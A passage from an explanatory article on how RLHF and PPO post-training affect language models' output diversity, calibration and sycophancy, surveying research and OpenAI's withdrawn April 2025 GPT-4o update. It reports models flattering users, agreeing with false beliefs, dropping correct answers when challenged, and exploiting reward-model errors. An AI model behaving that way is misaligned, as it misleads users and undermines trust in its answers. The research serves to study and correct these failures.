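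*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* measures variety only among outputs that meet a quality threshold. Preference-tuned models showed more variety by this measure than base or supervised models because more of their outputs met the threshold, even though they used a narrower range of words and sentence structures.

A base model may not be the right standard either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares models with people. It divides the typical similarity between two of a model's answers to the same prompt by the typical similarity between two people's answers. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

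On programming problems, four small instruction-tuned models had ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, so some varied more than human programmers did. On survey questions, three of the four varied less than people did, with ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. Supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both above and below. Skobelev and colleagues didn't test PPO, but their results show why a fall in diversity can't count as damage without a standard for how diverse the answers should be.

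A narrow default is often appropriate for an assistant as long as the user can change it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products but should stop once it learns the user is vegan. They trained models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individual choice over group loyalty. The models then took that side by default, as intended, but became worse at arguing the other side when told to.

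The models failed mostly because they could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view; refusal explained only a small share of the failures. Training them only to identify the matching answer restored much of the lost ability and left their default view largely in place. A weaker KL penalty made the loss of ability worse. In the RLHF version of the experiment, Dierking and colleagues used two-option questions, deliberately rewarded only one side, and calculated the updates exactly instead of sampling answers with PPO. The result suggests that one-sided rewards can make models less able to give answers that suit the context, but the experiment did not measure this effect in any commercial assistant.

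### Confidence and calibration

A calibrated model is right about 70 per cent of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 70 per cent. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the base model with the post-trained model on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.007 to 0.074. OpenAI's chart labels the post-trained model "ppo", but the comparison covers everything OpenAI did after pretraining, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from PPO and how much from supervised fine-tuning.

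The optimal-policy formula shows how PPO could cause such a change. Suppose a calibrated base model gives one answer a probability of 70 per cent and another 30 per cent, and a reward model with the same uncertainty scores the first answer 0.85 points higher. At a β of 0.05, the optimal policy gives the first answer practically all the probability, even though that answer is still right only 70 per cent of the time. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, likewise describes the answers of RLHF models as skewed towards the more likely options.

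A model can retain information about its uncertainty after RLHF. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that an RLHF model looked badly calibrated, but raising its temperature largely corrected this. Where the reward favours answers to which the model already gave high probability, training has much the same effect as lowering the temperature, so a user can reverse it by raising the temperature.

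Most users never see the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, only what it writes about its confidence. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude to state how confident they were. The stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' probabilities, often with half the calibration error.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that RLHF also made models express too much confidence in their answers. They traced this to reward models that gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, regardless of quality. Two modified versions of PPO reduced the calibration error while performing about as well as the ordinary one, so at least part of the problem lay in the reward. Human raters have a similar weakness, since the crowdworkers in Hosking's study found the fewest errors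 in the most confident answers.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user rather than tell the truth. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested five leading assistants of the time in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). The assistants changed correct answers when users challenged them, repeated users' mistakes and adjusted their feedback on a text to match the user's opinion of it. The researchers also analysed human comparisons of replies that Anthropic had collected to train its models. They found that agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply people chose, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

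People and reward models also sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Optimising against a reward model increased some forms of sycophancy but not all. The assistants came from different developers and were trained differently, so their behaviour alone couldn't establish what caused the sycophancy.

#### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues used the optimal-policy formula to work out when RLHF makes a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with it. M_agree is the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing answers, and M_correct is the same average over the answers that correct the user. After perfect training, the share that agrees is

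$$p^* = \frac{p\,M_{\text{agree}}}{p\,M_{\text{agree}} + (1-p)\,M_{\text{correct}}}$$

Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when M_agree is larger than M_correct, unless the starting model never agrees with the mistake, in which case p is zero and stays zero.

Training can make a model agree with users' mistakes more often even when the reward model scores corrections higher on average. Suppose 20 per cent of the answers agree at first, and every correction scores 1.0. Of the agreeing answers, 90 per cent score 0.8 and the other 10 per cent, which are especially charming, score 1.4, so the average is 0.86. If β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 1, training lowers the share of answers that agree to about 18 per cent. If β is 0.05, the share rises to about 99 per cent, because the weaker penalty lets training concentrate on the few highest-scoring answers.

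The bias has to enter through the human comparisons, in pairs where one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the user's mistake. If the Bradley–Terry model fits people's choices, the agreeing answers' average score minus the correcting answers' average score equals the average log-odds that people choose agreement. This average can be negative, favouring correction, even when people choose agreement more often than not. For example, if they choose it 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs and 1 per cent of the time in a tenth, they choose it 54 per cent of the time overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative.

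Raters may prefer an answer that agrees with a user's mistaken belief because agreeing seems kinder, or because they share the belief. Shapira and colleagues therefore suspect, but haven't tested, that this bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Anthropic collected its 2022 comparisons that way, while InstructGPT's labellers mostly judged answers to other people's prompts.

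#### Evidence for the condition

The researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief, such as a tentatively suggested wrong answer, to factual questions. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts.

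The researchers then used best-of-N sampling to increase the optimisation pressure. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and more truthful on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its supervised counterpart. The best-of-N result is the better test of the condition, because the PPO comparison used existing models and didn't vary the reward during training. When the researchers measured the reward models, they had also instructed a model to agree or disagree, so the 30 to 40 per cent may not hold for answers given without that instruction.

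#### A penalty for agreement

The proposed correction subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \beta \log\frac{M_{\text{agree}}}{M_{\text{correct}}}\right)$$

In the example with β at 0.05, λ is about 0.28 points, and the share that agrees returns to 20 per cent. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, this policy is closest to the result of ordinary RLHF. It prevents sycophancy from increasing but doesn't remove what the starting model already had.

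Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the researchers suggest using a single average penalty. Training would also need a program that reliably detects when a response agrees with a user's false belief, and users often imply such beliefs without stating them. A model trained with PPO could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, as models exploit a reward model's mistakes in over-optimisation. The researchers didn't train a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

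#### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and published its account of the cause in May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

According to that account, OpenAI trains such updates with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, using rewards from several sources. This update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes this weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and notes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. Newer data and changes to the use of memory may also have contributed, although each of the update's changes had looked beneficial by itself.

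The usual evaluations did not detect the sycophancy. Automatic tests gave good results, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model because the other results were good. Users can favour a model for qualities that don't serve them, much as the raters in Wen's experiment approved more wrong answers after PPO.

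The episode fits the theory well, because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect the strongest bias in that situation. It also shows that a reward can reduce sycophancy, since OpenAI says the earlier reward had restrained it.

However, comparing the model before and after the update can't isolate the effect of PPO. OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't name the algorithm. Both versions had been through reinforcement learning, so the comparison shows the effect of changing the mixture of rewards and data. Any algorithm that optimized the new rewards effectively could have produced a similar model. Isolating PPO's effect would require training the same starting model on the same rewards and data with another algorithm, and OpenAI has published no such comparison.
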